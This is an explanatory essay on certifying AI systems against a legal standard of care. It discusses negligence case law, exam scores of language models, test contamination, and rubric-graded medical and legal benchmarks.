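# What it would take to certify an AI system as meeting a professional standard of care

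## What a professional standard of care is, and what a certificate would have to claim

A standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonably competent member of a profession in the circumstances. Courts apply it when a patient or client sues a doctor, lawyer or other professional over harm. It is part of the law of negligence, under which people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. The standard is far below perfection, so a professional can meet it even when a patient dies in surgery or a client loses a case.

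Software has started to do some of this work. Britain's National Health Service uses machine-learning systems to help read prostate scans and assess strokes, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026). A hospital buying such a system would like to know in advance whether it is good enough, and a certifier could in principle tell it. A certification claim is a statement by a named body that a given version of a system, used for a given purpose, meets a stated standard with stated confidence for a stated time. Proposed evidence for such a claim includes professional examinations, marked samples of realistic work, clearance as a medical device, licences that widen in stages, and review by independent certifiers. Another proposal is to let courts judge the system after harm has occurred.

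All of these rely on an idea that judges developed for people, one case at a time, after something had gone wrong. A certifier would apply it to software in advance, across thousands of cases.

### A missed diagnosis

In 1959 two ophthalmologists fitted Barbara Helling with contact lenses for nearsightedness. She came back many times between 1963 and 1968 with problems they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Dr Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms. She was 32. She had lost essentially all her peripheral vision, and her central vision had shrunk to about 5 degrees by 10. She sued, and the Supreme Court of Washington decided the case, *Helling v. Carey*, in 1974.

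A claimant like Helling has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, showing that each is more likely than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out these four elements, though some lawyers split causation in two and count five.

Duty was easy to establish. A doctor owes professional care from the moment of undertaking to treat someone, and Helling had been a patient for nine years. Hall points out in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that courts have found that moment on thin evidence, sometimes only a booked appointment. Breach means conduct below the standard of care, and the two sides fought over whether the failure to test her eyes earlier met that definition. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote. Dr Carey testified that Helling had probably had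 glaucoma for ten years or longer, so an earlier test would have caught it while treatment could still halt it. The injury was her lost sight. Without an injury there is no claim, however bad the conduct. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic citation but is not liable for negligence.

A certifier who tests software before release has no injured patient and no injury to trace to a cause. Such a test could bear more directly on breach than on the other three elements, so how courts decide breach matters a great deal.

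### Custom, and the courts that overrode it

A jury judges most defendants by what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and it may find that everyone in a trade was too careless. Professionals have traditionally been judged more leniently, by what their colleagues do. New York's Court of Appeals gave the classic American version of this rule in *Pike v. Honsinger*, which a medical journal reported that year as *Restates the Law Relating to Malpractice* (1898). The court said a physician must have the learning and skill that physicians in the locality ordinarily possess, but need not be exceptionally gifted.

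The English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam was given electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints and was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either precaution. He lost because a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper is not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) confirms that this is still the test for diagnosis and treatment.

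Choi explains that American courts also hold lawyers liable only for departing from an established custom of practice, and that following a recognised minority school is enough to meet that standard. One minor difference is that a lawyer's duty rarely starts without an explicit understanding about the scope of the work, whereas a doctor's can start almost by accident. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, but they make an exception for professional malpractice. The exception matters for legal clients because a botched contract or a missed filing deadline usually costs them only money.

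Custom appeals to anyone who wants to certify an AI system, because they can learn what practitioners do by watching or asking them. Berz adds that it makes verdicts more predictable and shields defendants from a judge's biases. But it also protects outdated habits and exposes innovators to liability. A system that departed from common practice because it had found something better would fail a test based only on custom.

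Judges have sometimes refused to let a trade set its own standard. The best-known example is Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The tugs' radios belonged to the masters personally and did not work, so neither master heard the evening forecast of strong winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder morning report. The tugs' owner argued that coastal carriers did not generally supply radios, and only one line did. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." He did not need to go that far, because by his own account there was no settled custom about radios to override.

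In Helling's case, experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 people that young had it, against 2 or 3 per cent of those over 40. The jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Washington reversed and held them negligent as a matter of law, because the test was cheap, harmless and conclusive and the disease was devastating. Justice Utter agreed with the result, but it seemed illogical to him for judges without medical training to call doctors unreasonable when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He would have preferred to call it liability without fault. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court held that the rule had survived a later state statute.

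English judges kept a narrower power to reject professional opinion. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords considered whether a doctor should have intubated a two-year-old boy who suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed. The Lords held that expert opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical and defensible basis. The defence experts' opinion met that test, and the claim failed. Courts rarely reject professional opinion on this ground, though Berz notes that they have used it to scrutinise doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

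### The American restatement

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, revised its account of medical malpractice. Its Restatements organise judge-made law and influence how it develops, but courts don't have to follow them. Under the revised version, a doctor must meet the level of care, skill and knowledge that comparable practitioners would regard as competent in similar circumstances. *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) describes this as a move from what professionals do to what they judge to be competent. The two usually coincide. When they differ, doctors are no longer protected by following a practice that most physicians follow but regard as deficient, and an unusual treatment no longer counts against them if their peers think it reasonable.

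The drafters did not go as far as the Washington court. In one of their illustrations, which has facts close to Helling's, the patient makes a common-sense argument about costs and benefits but calls no expert witness, and loses.

Nikolic finds a gap in the new text. In another illustration, a surgeon uses an older tourniquet technique, and the patient's expert testifies that it damages nerves and that other techniques are now preferable. There is no breach if a respectable minority of competent physicians still uses the technique, but there is if the experts testify that the profession no longer accepts it. The commentary doesn't settle what should happen when the evidence of avoidable harm is strong and a respectable minority still uses the technique. Nikolic argues that professional acceptance should then stop protecting the practice, because the drafters defer to professionals only because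 they know things jurors do not, and that reason no longer applies where the evidence shows the professionals are wrong. He concedes that this could invite hindsight and closer judicial scrutiny of clinical judgment, but answers that the test would consider only evidence available at the time of care.

A certifier has to tell the people marking an AI system's answers whether an answer should pass because respectable doctors would accept it or because the evidence supports it. The two instructions will produce different scores on disputed treatments.

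A certifier cannot simply adopt practice guidelines as the standard of care. Under the Restatement, a doctor can cite compliance with an authoritative guideline in defence, but a patient cannot prove breach merely by showing a departure from one, since guidelines often recommend more than competence requires. Two critics, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, call this arrangement unfair to patients, and *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* replies to their objection. Whichever side is right, a checklist copied from guidelines would fail some answers that a court would accept.

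The standard also varies by place. In the United States, state law sets it, as McNair and Price (2019) explain in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt the Restatement at different times and to varying degrees, with many courts still relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. New York's highest court has called custom the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis. A claim that a system "meets the standard of care" is therefore incomplete unless it names a jurisdiction.

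### Licence, competence and conduct

The law distinguishes between holding a licence, being competent and meeting the standard of care, which people often confuse. A licence is legal permission to practise or provide a professional service within a stated scope, and the authority that granted it can limit or withdraw it. Competence is general ability that someone has demonstrated, for instance by passing examinations or working for years under supervision. Whether someone met the standard of care depends on their conduct in a particular case, which experts assess afterwards.

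In 1898, New York judges distinguished a physician's competence from his conduct. They held that he could be liable for lacking the necessary skill, for failing to use reasonable care in exercising it, or for failing to use his best judgment. An excellent surgeon who skips a check one afternoon has breached the standard, and her record is no defence. A licence doesn't change the standard either. Choi observes that courts judge a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager by the same measure on the road.

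An AI system's examination score is evidence of competence, and a state's permission for it to prescribe would be a licence, but neither shows whether its advice to a particular patient was acceptable.

The standard of care binds people and companies, not programs, so a court asks whether those who designed, tested, deployed or used a program were careless. Saying that an AI system "meets the standard of care" is therefore shorthand. The most workable reading is that the system's output would have been acceptable if a competent professional had produced it in the same circumstances.

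### Judging an act and measuring a rate

Even on that reading, a court judges one act, while a test measures how often errors occur over many cases.

Cervical screening shows how much an accepted detection rate can differ from a standard of care. Screeners look at slides of cells and decide which are normal. British national standards published in 1996 accepted that a primary screener would detect only 85 to 96 per cent of abnormal smears, Insurance Times reported. Three women developed cancer and had hysterectomies after East Kent's screeners passed their smears as negative. They sued and won. The health authority appealed with the backing of the Department of Health, which feared that the ruling demanded unattainable accuracy and could threaten the national programme, according to *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999). The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Penney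 and Others v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). It said that nobody expected screening to be fully reliable, and that the questions were what was on the slide, what a careful screener would have seen there, and whether a competent screener could have passed it.

A screener who detects 90 per cent of abnormal smears, comfortably inside the national range, passes 100 out of every 1,000 abnormal slides as normal. Suppose two screeners each miss 100 slides at this rate. If all of the first screener's misses were slides with a few ambiguous cells, on which competent colleagues would have split, that screener has not breached the standard of care. If 20 of the second screener's misses showed glaring abnormalities, that screener has breached it 20 times, even though their detection rates are identical.

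The same dispute broke out in Ireland. In Ruth Morrissey's case, a High Court judge said that a screener should have "absolute confidence" that a smear is normal before clearing it. The Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland (RCSI, 2019) objected that this was impossible and that good programmes expect some false negatives every year. The Supreme Court's Chief Justice dismissed the "doomsday predictions" (The Irish Times, *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed*). He pointed out that the trial judge had examined two decisions about a single 2012 slide. The judge found the laboratory negligent in treating the slide as adequate for a reading, but not in missing suspicious material on it, because competent screeners could have differed about that. The experts had agreed that a screener should not give a clear result when in doubt. One could test software against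 that rule of conduct, but only by looking at how it handles doubtful slides, because its overall accuracy would be very little evidence of whether it follows the rule.

A method can be highly accurate and still breach the standard of care. The ophthalmologists habitually did not test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which amounted to assuming that none of them had it. On the figures at trial, that assumption was right for 24,999 people in 25,000, or 99.996 per cent, but the Supreme Court of Washington still found negligence. Software that had learned this habit from the profession's records would have been just as accurate.

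Berz writes, "The law's concern is not with the average, but with the particular." Statistical performance can help a court judge the size of a risk, but the court also weighs how serious the harm would be, how burdensome a precaution would have been and how useful the activity was. Berz also worries that a good average can hide a system's poor performance for a group of patients, such as those with rare conditions.

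Rates are still useful. Berz is writing about clinicians who decide whether to use or follow a tool. A fixed version of a piece of software tends to treat similar cases more consistently than a clinician does, so a certifier can infer a good deal about similar outputs from a court's verdict on one. A certifier can also get closer to the legal question by having experts examine each serious error and decide whether a competent practitioner could have made it. The share of cases that fail this review is an estimate of the breach rate, which is a better measure than the error rate. The estimate depends on experts who will sometimes disagree, and even a very low breach rate doesn't excuse anyone when a breach occurs. A certifier can honestly claim only that breaches are rarer than some figure.

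### The parts of a certification claim

The table shows what a certifier would have to specify for a hypothetical system that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs without a doctor looking at each request. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the blood-pressure system |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.3, meaning this model with these instructions, this drug database and these rules for referral |
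| Intended use | Renewing five named drugs at an unchanged dose for 90 days, in one named state, for adults under 75 whom a clinician has already diagnosed and treated; everyone else goes to a clinician |
| Comparator | Primary-care doctors in that state, deciding on the same requests from the same records |
| Measured outcome and threshold | Dangerous renewals, which at least two of three independent doctors say no competent doctor would have issued: fewer than 1 in 1,000, and no more than 1 in 2,000 above the doctors' own rate. Needless refusals or referrals: fewer than 1 in 20 |
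| Statistical confidence | 95 per cent for each threshold |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, ending early if the version or the relevant medical advice changes |
| Who answers for error | The company that operates the system, with insurance; a named clinic for the patients it receives by referral |

The intended use determines whether the software replaces a professional's decision or only informs it. McNair and Price treat this distinction as central to how American regulators classify medical software. A certificate for one use does not cover the other.

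The comparator is the person, group or system whose performance sets the level to be met. Here it is a group of ordinary doctors, and choosing a different group could change the result. McNair and Price propose as a minimum that care involving AI should be no worse than conventional care. Statisticians call such a finding non-inferiority, which means that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 1 in 2,000.

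The outcome has to include the harm from wrongly refusing renewals as well as the harm from issuing dangerous ones. A system that refused every request would never issue a dangerous renewal, but its patients would run out of medicine.

The 95 per cent confidence figure means that if the true rate of dangerous renewals were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the test would wrongly pass the system at most 5 times in 100. It does not mean that any given renewal is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

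The certificate would need an expiry date even if the software never changed. Under the Restatement, reasonable care depends on the state of medical knowledge when the care is given, so a new finding about one of the five drugs could make it a breach to approve a renewal that was acceptable a year earlier.

The remaining question is who answers for errors. Berz points out that an AI system is a proprietary tool that a distant company designed and controls, not an employee whose negligence the employer would have to pay for. Hall and his colleagues acknowledge that many bad medical outcomes come from poor system design or several mistakes reinforcing one another, while courts still assign responsibility to individual professionals. A certificate's effect on legal liability is a separate matter, but the certifier can at least require a named party to accept claims from injured patients, of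 which there could be many. If the system handled 200,000 renewals a year, up to 199 could be dangerous without making the certificate false or invalid, and any patient injured by one could sue.

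## The view that passing the professional examination is evidence enough

The simplest proposal for certifying an AI system is to give it the same examination that human professionals take and accept the result. Almost every American state requires lawyers to pass an examination before they can practise, and every state requires doctors to pass one. New lawyers don't also have to prove that they will make a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in a thousand.

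The proposal has considerable merit. People outside the AI industry write the questions, and tens of thousands of candidates sit the same papers each year, so a certifier can compare a system's score with human scores. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, the non-profit organisation that develops the bar exam, describes its purpose in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test* (2026) as good admission practice "for the benefit and protection of the public". If a given score protects the public well enough from an incompetent person, anyone who rejects the same score from a program should be able to explain how the program differs. The program's evidence could even be better in one respect, because a certifier could test a model on every new edition of the exam, whereas a lawyer passes once and may practise for forty years.

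Illinois Tech's press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) announced that OpenAI's model had passed and that this proved a program could do complex legal work at least as well as humans.

### What the exams contain and who sets the pass mark

Many states share the Uniform Bar Examination, which takes 12 hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe its parts in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Candidates have six hours to answer 200 multiple-choice questions, which are worth half of the 400 points. They also answer six half-hour essay questions, worth 120 points in total, and complete two 90-minute tasks, worth 80 points in total, in which they draft a document, such as a memo, from a file of legal materials. A strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another.

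State courts set the pass mark. New York and Illinois require 266 points, and most other states that use the exam require 270. Washington's supreme court recently lowered its mark by six points and let people who had sat the exam since 2020 reapply, according to FindLaw, so some candidates who had failed could qualify without retaking it. The NextGen exam began replacing the old one in ten jurisdictions in July 2026, after years of criticism that the old exam tested obscure doctrine more than lawyering. The bar examiners recommend a range for the new exam's pass mark, and each court chooses its own mark.

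Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps, which range from basic science to managing patients. They usually take the last step after starting supervised hospital training. A typical question describes one patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step.

Examiners often set a pass mark by asking a panel of practitioners how often a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, then adding up their estimates. They intend a pass to show minimum competence at entry to the profession. The panel pictures the barely competent candidate as a person who has been through law school or medical school.

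### GPT-4's bar exam score

In late 2022 GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored at most 50.3 per cent on a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice part, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, predicted that a language model would soon pass that part. Within months they and two colleagues had tested GPT-4 on the whole exam.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" tested the model on a full-length practice paper of official past questions, along with the essay questions and drafting tasks from July 2022. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, averaged over repeated runs, against 68 per cent for the average student. Members of the research team gave its written answers an average of 4.2 out of 6. The total came to about 297 points, enough to pass in every state that used the exam. GPT-4 did worse than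 students in two of the seven subjects, including torts, which covers the law of negligence.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4's bar exam score at 298, in the top 10 per cent of test takers. It did not explain how OpenAI had calculated the percentile, and the bar examiners do not publish percentiles for the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fitted a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. The median February score was about 264, just below the Illinois pass mark, while the July median was about 282.

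Martínez kept the score at 298 and changed the comparison group. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. He then removed everyone who scored below 270 to approximate the people who become lawyers. His estimates of GPT-4's percentile were as follows.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
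|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

He also doubted the written score. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide for each question and first mark 30 sample essays blind to make sure they agree with one another. Katz and his colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland, and initially knew which answers were the model's. They also gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. Still, a small error in the written score would greatly change its ranking. Martínez estimated that a score nine points lower would have moved GPT-4's written work from the 15th percentile to below the 5th among those who passed.

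The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, as VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the pass mark even where that mark was 270, and Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change the outcome. But headlines misrepresented the percentile as showing that GPT-4 beat 90 per cent of lawyers, which the data did not support. The February chart ranked it against exam candidates, more than half of whom had scored too low to become lawyers in Illinois.

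The wording of the instructions also affected the score. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice part right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5 per cent with tailored instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. An exam score therefore applies to a model used with particular instructions, and a certificate that named only the model would omit a factor that can change the score by more than eight points.

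### Scores in 2026

It is no longer remarkable for an AI system to pass a professional examination. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that, on 200 official practice questions for the bar exam, ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. Descrybe sells a competing product, for which it reports a perfect score, and it could not rule out that the questions were in the systems' training data. Law professors at the University of Maryland marked GPT-5.5's answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students' and gave it grades from A+ to B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes them as finding no clear improvement over OpenAI's o3, which had taken their exams a year earlier.

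The medical scores are at least as high. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA, a public collection of USMLE questions. The two best models each scored 94.7 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for human experts and a human pass mark of 60 per cent. On Japan's medical licensing exam, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6 to 97.2 per cent for four models from 2025.

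### What a score has to support

Whether such scores would justify certifying a system depends on their validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from them. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, stress that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score in a particular context, not to the test itself. An exam could be valid for admitting law graduates but not for approving software.

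The approach comes from Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing. He treats a decision based on a test as the end of a chain of inferences, and the argument for that decision is only as good as the least plausible of them. An examiner turns answers into a score, takes the score as a sign of how the candidate would do on other similar questions, infers from that how the candidate would do in practice, and then admits or refuses the candidate.

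The multiple-choice parts are fairly easy to score because the same answer key applies to a model and a person. But the keys contain mistakes, so a good model can lose marks. Across the four question sets that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, none of the twelve models in their main comparison was marked correct on 107 of the questions. They had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the official answers to these questions, and it classified 65 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

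### Altered questions and leaked questions

A law graduate who does well on one edition of the bar exam will probably do about as well on the next. This is less certain for a model, because it may have seen the questions and answers in its training data, or it may be relying on patterns in the answer options that have little to do with medicine or law.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for the second problem by replacing the right answer in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and leaving the rest unchanged. If the right answer had been "Reassurance", for example, a doctor who knew that the patient needed only reassurance would reject every other option and choose the new one. A clinician confirmed that 68 altered questions still had a correct answer, and the researchers tested six models on the original and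 altered versions.

All six models did worse. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 correct answers to 29, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 63 to 57. The other reasoning model, o3-mini, got 11 fewer right, and the remaining three got between 18 and 25 fewer. A defender of current systems could fairly reply that the reasoning models' scores fell least and that most leading models now reason in this way. But 68 questions is a small sample (the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points). No doctors took the altered test, and some might also have hesitated to choose "None of the other answers".

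In a later test of newer models, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options altogether from three sets of medical questions and had twelve models write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Every model lost at least about 24 points, including those released in 2026, and the two that Google had specialised for medicine lost the most. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the options.

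They are probably right about the direction, but the 31-point drop overstates the problem. People also find it harder to write an answer than to choose one, and the study has no human scores for the open version. Some questions make little sense without their options. One dental question asks only for "the true statement" about a particular molar, so even an excellent dentist could not know which true statement the examiner had in mind.

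Leaked exam questions are also a concern. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and it reported the lower of the scores with and without them. It also checked the training data for the questions that Katz and his colleagues used and found none. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, objects that outsiders could not assess what the bar result meant because OpenAI gave no details of how it had built its training data.

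Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for leaks indirectly, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the missing question. The strongest models produced a recognisable match about a quarter of the time, which suggests memorisation, although a good student could sometimes infer a question from a distinctive set of options. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4 per cent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 per cent of those they could not. If memorised questions accounted for most of the score, the second figure should have been much lower.

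An exam held after a model's release is a better test because the model cannot have memorised the questions. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for Japan's 2025 and 2026 licensing exams, each marked out of about 500 points. DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 478 on the 2025 exam and 475 on the 2026 exam, held in February. For strong models, then, a score on one exam seems to be good evidence of how they will do on the next one in the same format, and leaked questions are a poor reason to dismiss their scores.

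### From the exam to practice

Passing the exam is much weaker evidence of competence in practice for a model than for a person. The bar exam leaves out most of what lawyers do, and its multiple-choice part resembles nothing they do. Martínez adds that it covers general principles rather than the law of any one state. The exam works tolerably for people because nearly everyone who sits it has the abilities it leaves out. A typical applicant has spent at least seven years in higher education, where teachers have watched her read, argue, miss deadlines and correct mistakes. A person who can pick the right rule on hearsay from four options can usually also notice that a client's letter lacks a date, and ask about it.

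Society does not accept an examination as evidence enough, even for people. In 2020, during the pandemic, Washington let recent law graduates practise without taking the bar exam, but no American state licenses people who have passed the exam and have no legal training. New doctors also work under supervision before they practise alone.

A model has no such background, and its abilities do not go together the way a doctor's do. In earlier work that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, researchers turned MedQA cases into consultations in which a model had to gather the findings step by step. Its diagnostic accuracy could drop to less than a tenth of its level when the question supplied all the findings. Those were older models, and current ones may well do better, but no human doctor with a good exam score would show a gap of that size. The exam supplies the relevant facts and little else, but choosing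 which facts to look for is a large part of a doctor's job.

The exam also hardly tests whether a candidate can recognise doubt and act on it. Spain's exam for residency places deducts marks for wrong answers, but a candidate still gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is above 25 per cent. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on it and found that even their least confident answers were right more often than that, so none of them could gain by leaving questions blank. A doctor who was 30 per cent sure of a diagnosis would be expected to order a test or ask a colleague. An exam that rewards guessing cannot show whether a system would hold back when in doubt, as the experts in Ruth Morrissey's case expected of screeners. Descrybe's results suggest that some would not, since 49 of the 52 wrong answers its three competitors gave showed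 no sign of uncertainty.

A defender of the exam could answer that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, since states admit lawyers even though a bar exam score is an imperfect guide to how well they will serve clients. That is a good argument for improving the bar exam, but it doesn't show that passing is enough evidence for a model, because states also rely on people's degrees and, for doctors, years of supervised practice. A developer could offer substitutes, such as expert-graded tasks or a period of supervised use, but the certificate would then be based mostly on those rather than on the exam.

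Finally, the pass mark is too low for software. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above 60 per cent on MedQA. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that can run on a good laptop, scored 67.5 per cent. If a pass were enough evidence, a hospital could start using that model now. A trainee doctor with the same score would learn under supervision from the third of the questions she got wrong, but a fixed version of a model would keep making the same mistakes with every patient.

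Raising the mark to 95 per cent would exclude the weak models, but the certifier of the blood-pressure system would still lack the information it needs. A general medical exam has few questions on any five drugs, and is unlikely to include one where the patient's record lists two different doses. An exam is more useful for rejecting systems than for certifying them, because a model that fails questions nearly every qualified doctor can answer is not worth testing further.

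## The view that graded samples of real work are the right test

Many people who build evaluations for medical and legal AI want to test the job itself, because an examination supplies the facts that a doctor or lawyer would have to find at work. A work-sample evaluation gives a system realistic professional tasks. Experts, or a grader built from their list of criteria (a rubric), then mark the results.

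The main argument for this kind of test is that it needs fewer assumptions than an exam. A certifier who has seen a system handle 500 real consultations well only has to assume that the next ones will be similar. The marking is also closer to what happens in court, where an expert reads the record and testifies about what a competent practitioner would have done. A physician who writes a rubric answers much the same question in advance. A rubric can also penalise a system for leaving something out, which a multiple-choice question cannot do because the right answer is listed among the options.

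*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task of this kind from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. In a short note, a partner asks for a memo on how the $458 million sale of a fictional software company would affect its contracts. The system gets a folder with eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter. The rubric for the memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the folder.

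### Building the test

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough medical examples, a test called NOHARM built from real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. The team started with 4,356 of these consultations at Stanford Health Care. Three physicians read a random selection from ten specialties and picked 149 that had enough detail and clinical significance. The team changed ages, lab values and other details to keep patients from being identified. Specialists then had to approve each case and its recommended answer, which left 100 cases, ten per specialty. For each case, specialists also chose ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history, producing 1,000 variants.

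To write the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case and merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. Three doctors then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A 9 meant leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 meant doing it could cause severe harm, and ratings from 4 to 6 meant the action was debatable. The team counted a harm as severe only if all three doctors did.

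Lawyers more often write the answer themselves. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote the 413 research questions about American law in *Legal Research Bench*, with a model answer, a list of authorities and a rubric for each. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the work at about four attorney-hours per question, and at least one other attorney reviewed each question. *LexRubric* (2026) describes three rounds of work on each case by three different legal experts, who earned between $44 and $74 each.

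Criteria differ in importance, so builders give them different numbers of points. The attorneys used one, two or three. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24 because those weights kept the ranking of the systems stable, not because doctors thought a severe harm was 24 times as bad as a mild one. That is a reasonable way to compare products, but a certifier would want weights based on how much patients would suffer.

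A language model marks the answers, because running NOHARM in full on a single system produces 1,100 management plans, too many for doctors to mark each time a company releases a new version. The model extracts each recommended action from a plan and matches it to the rubric, and another model reviews the result. To check this automated marking, the team compared it with three physicians on 1,410 individual marks. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.804 between the automated marker and the physicians and 0.784 among the physicians themselves.

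### A dangerous answer with a good score

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks an AI system to explain her home readings and tell her what to do next. Her record, which the system can read, includes a positive pregnancy test from last week. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so a competent doctor would stop it and arrange a safer drug. The system's answer is clear and friendly but never mentions the pregnancy.

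| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops lisinopril because of the pregnancy and arranges a same-day call about a safer drug | 10 | No |
| Interprets the home readings correctly | 7 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 7 | Yes |
| Explains how to measure blood pressure at home | 6 | Yes |
| Gives sound advice on salt, alcohol and exercise | 5 | Yes |
| Sets a date for the next check | 5 | Yes |

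The answer earns 30 of 40 points, or 75 per cent. If the system scores 95 per cent on each of 99 other cases, its average is 94.8 per cent. A system that meets the pregnancy criterion and scores 90 per cent on all 100 cases would rank below it. Tripling that criterion to 30 points would hardly help, because it would cut the score on this case to 50 per cent but the average only to 94.55 per cent.

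One solution is all-pass grading, in which an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is incomplete, because either missing risk could change the price. But all-pass grading would also fail an answer to the pregnant patient if its only flaw was not mentioning salt. A certifier would do better to count the cases that contain a severe error and report that number separately from the average.

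### Medical evaluations

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and that GPT-4.1 marks the answers. Points earned for the good parts of an answer can offset points lost for the bad parts, as in the lisinopril example.

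Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations in which the user is a clinician. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The developers of a specialised medical model reported 66.2 in *Cura 1T* (2026), though scores from developers' own runs are only roughly comparable.

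It is hard to tell from these numbers whether a system is safe. A score of 59 does not mean that 41 per cent of the answers were wrong, because a rubric awards points for everything a thorough answer would include, and most of what a typical answer leaves out is not dangerous. OpenAI also ran a test that measures something different. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4 per cent is about 28 responses, and some of those could have been very dangerous.

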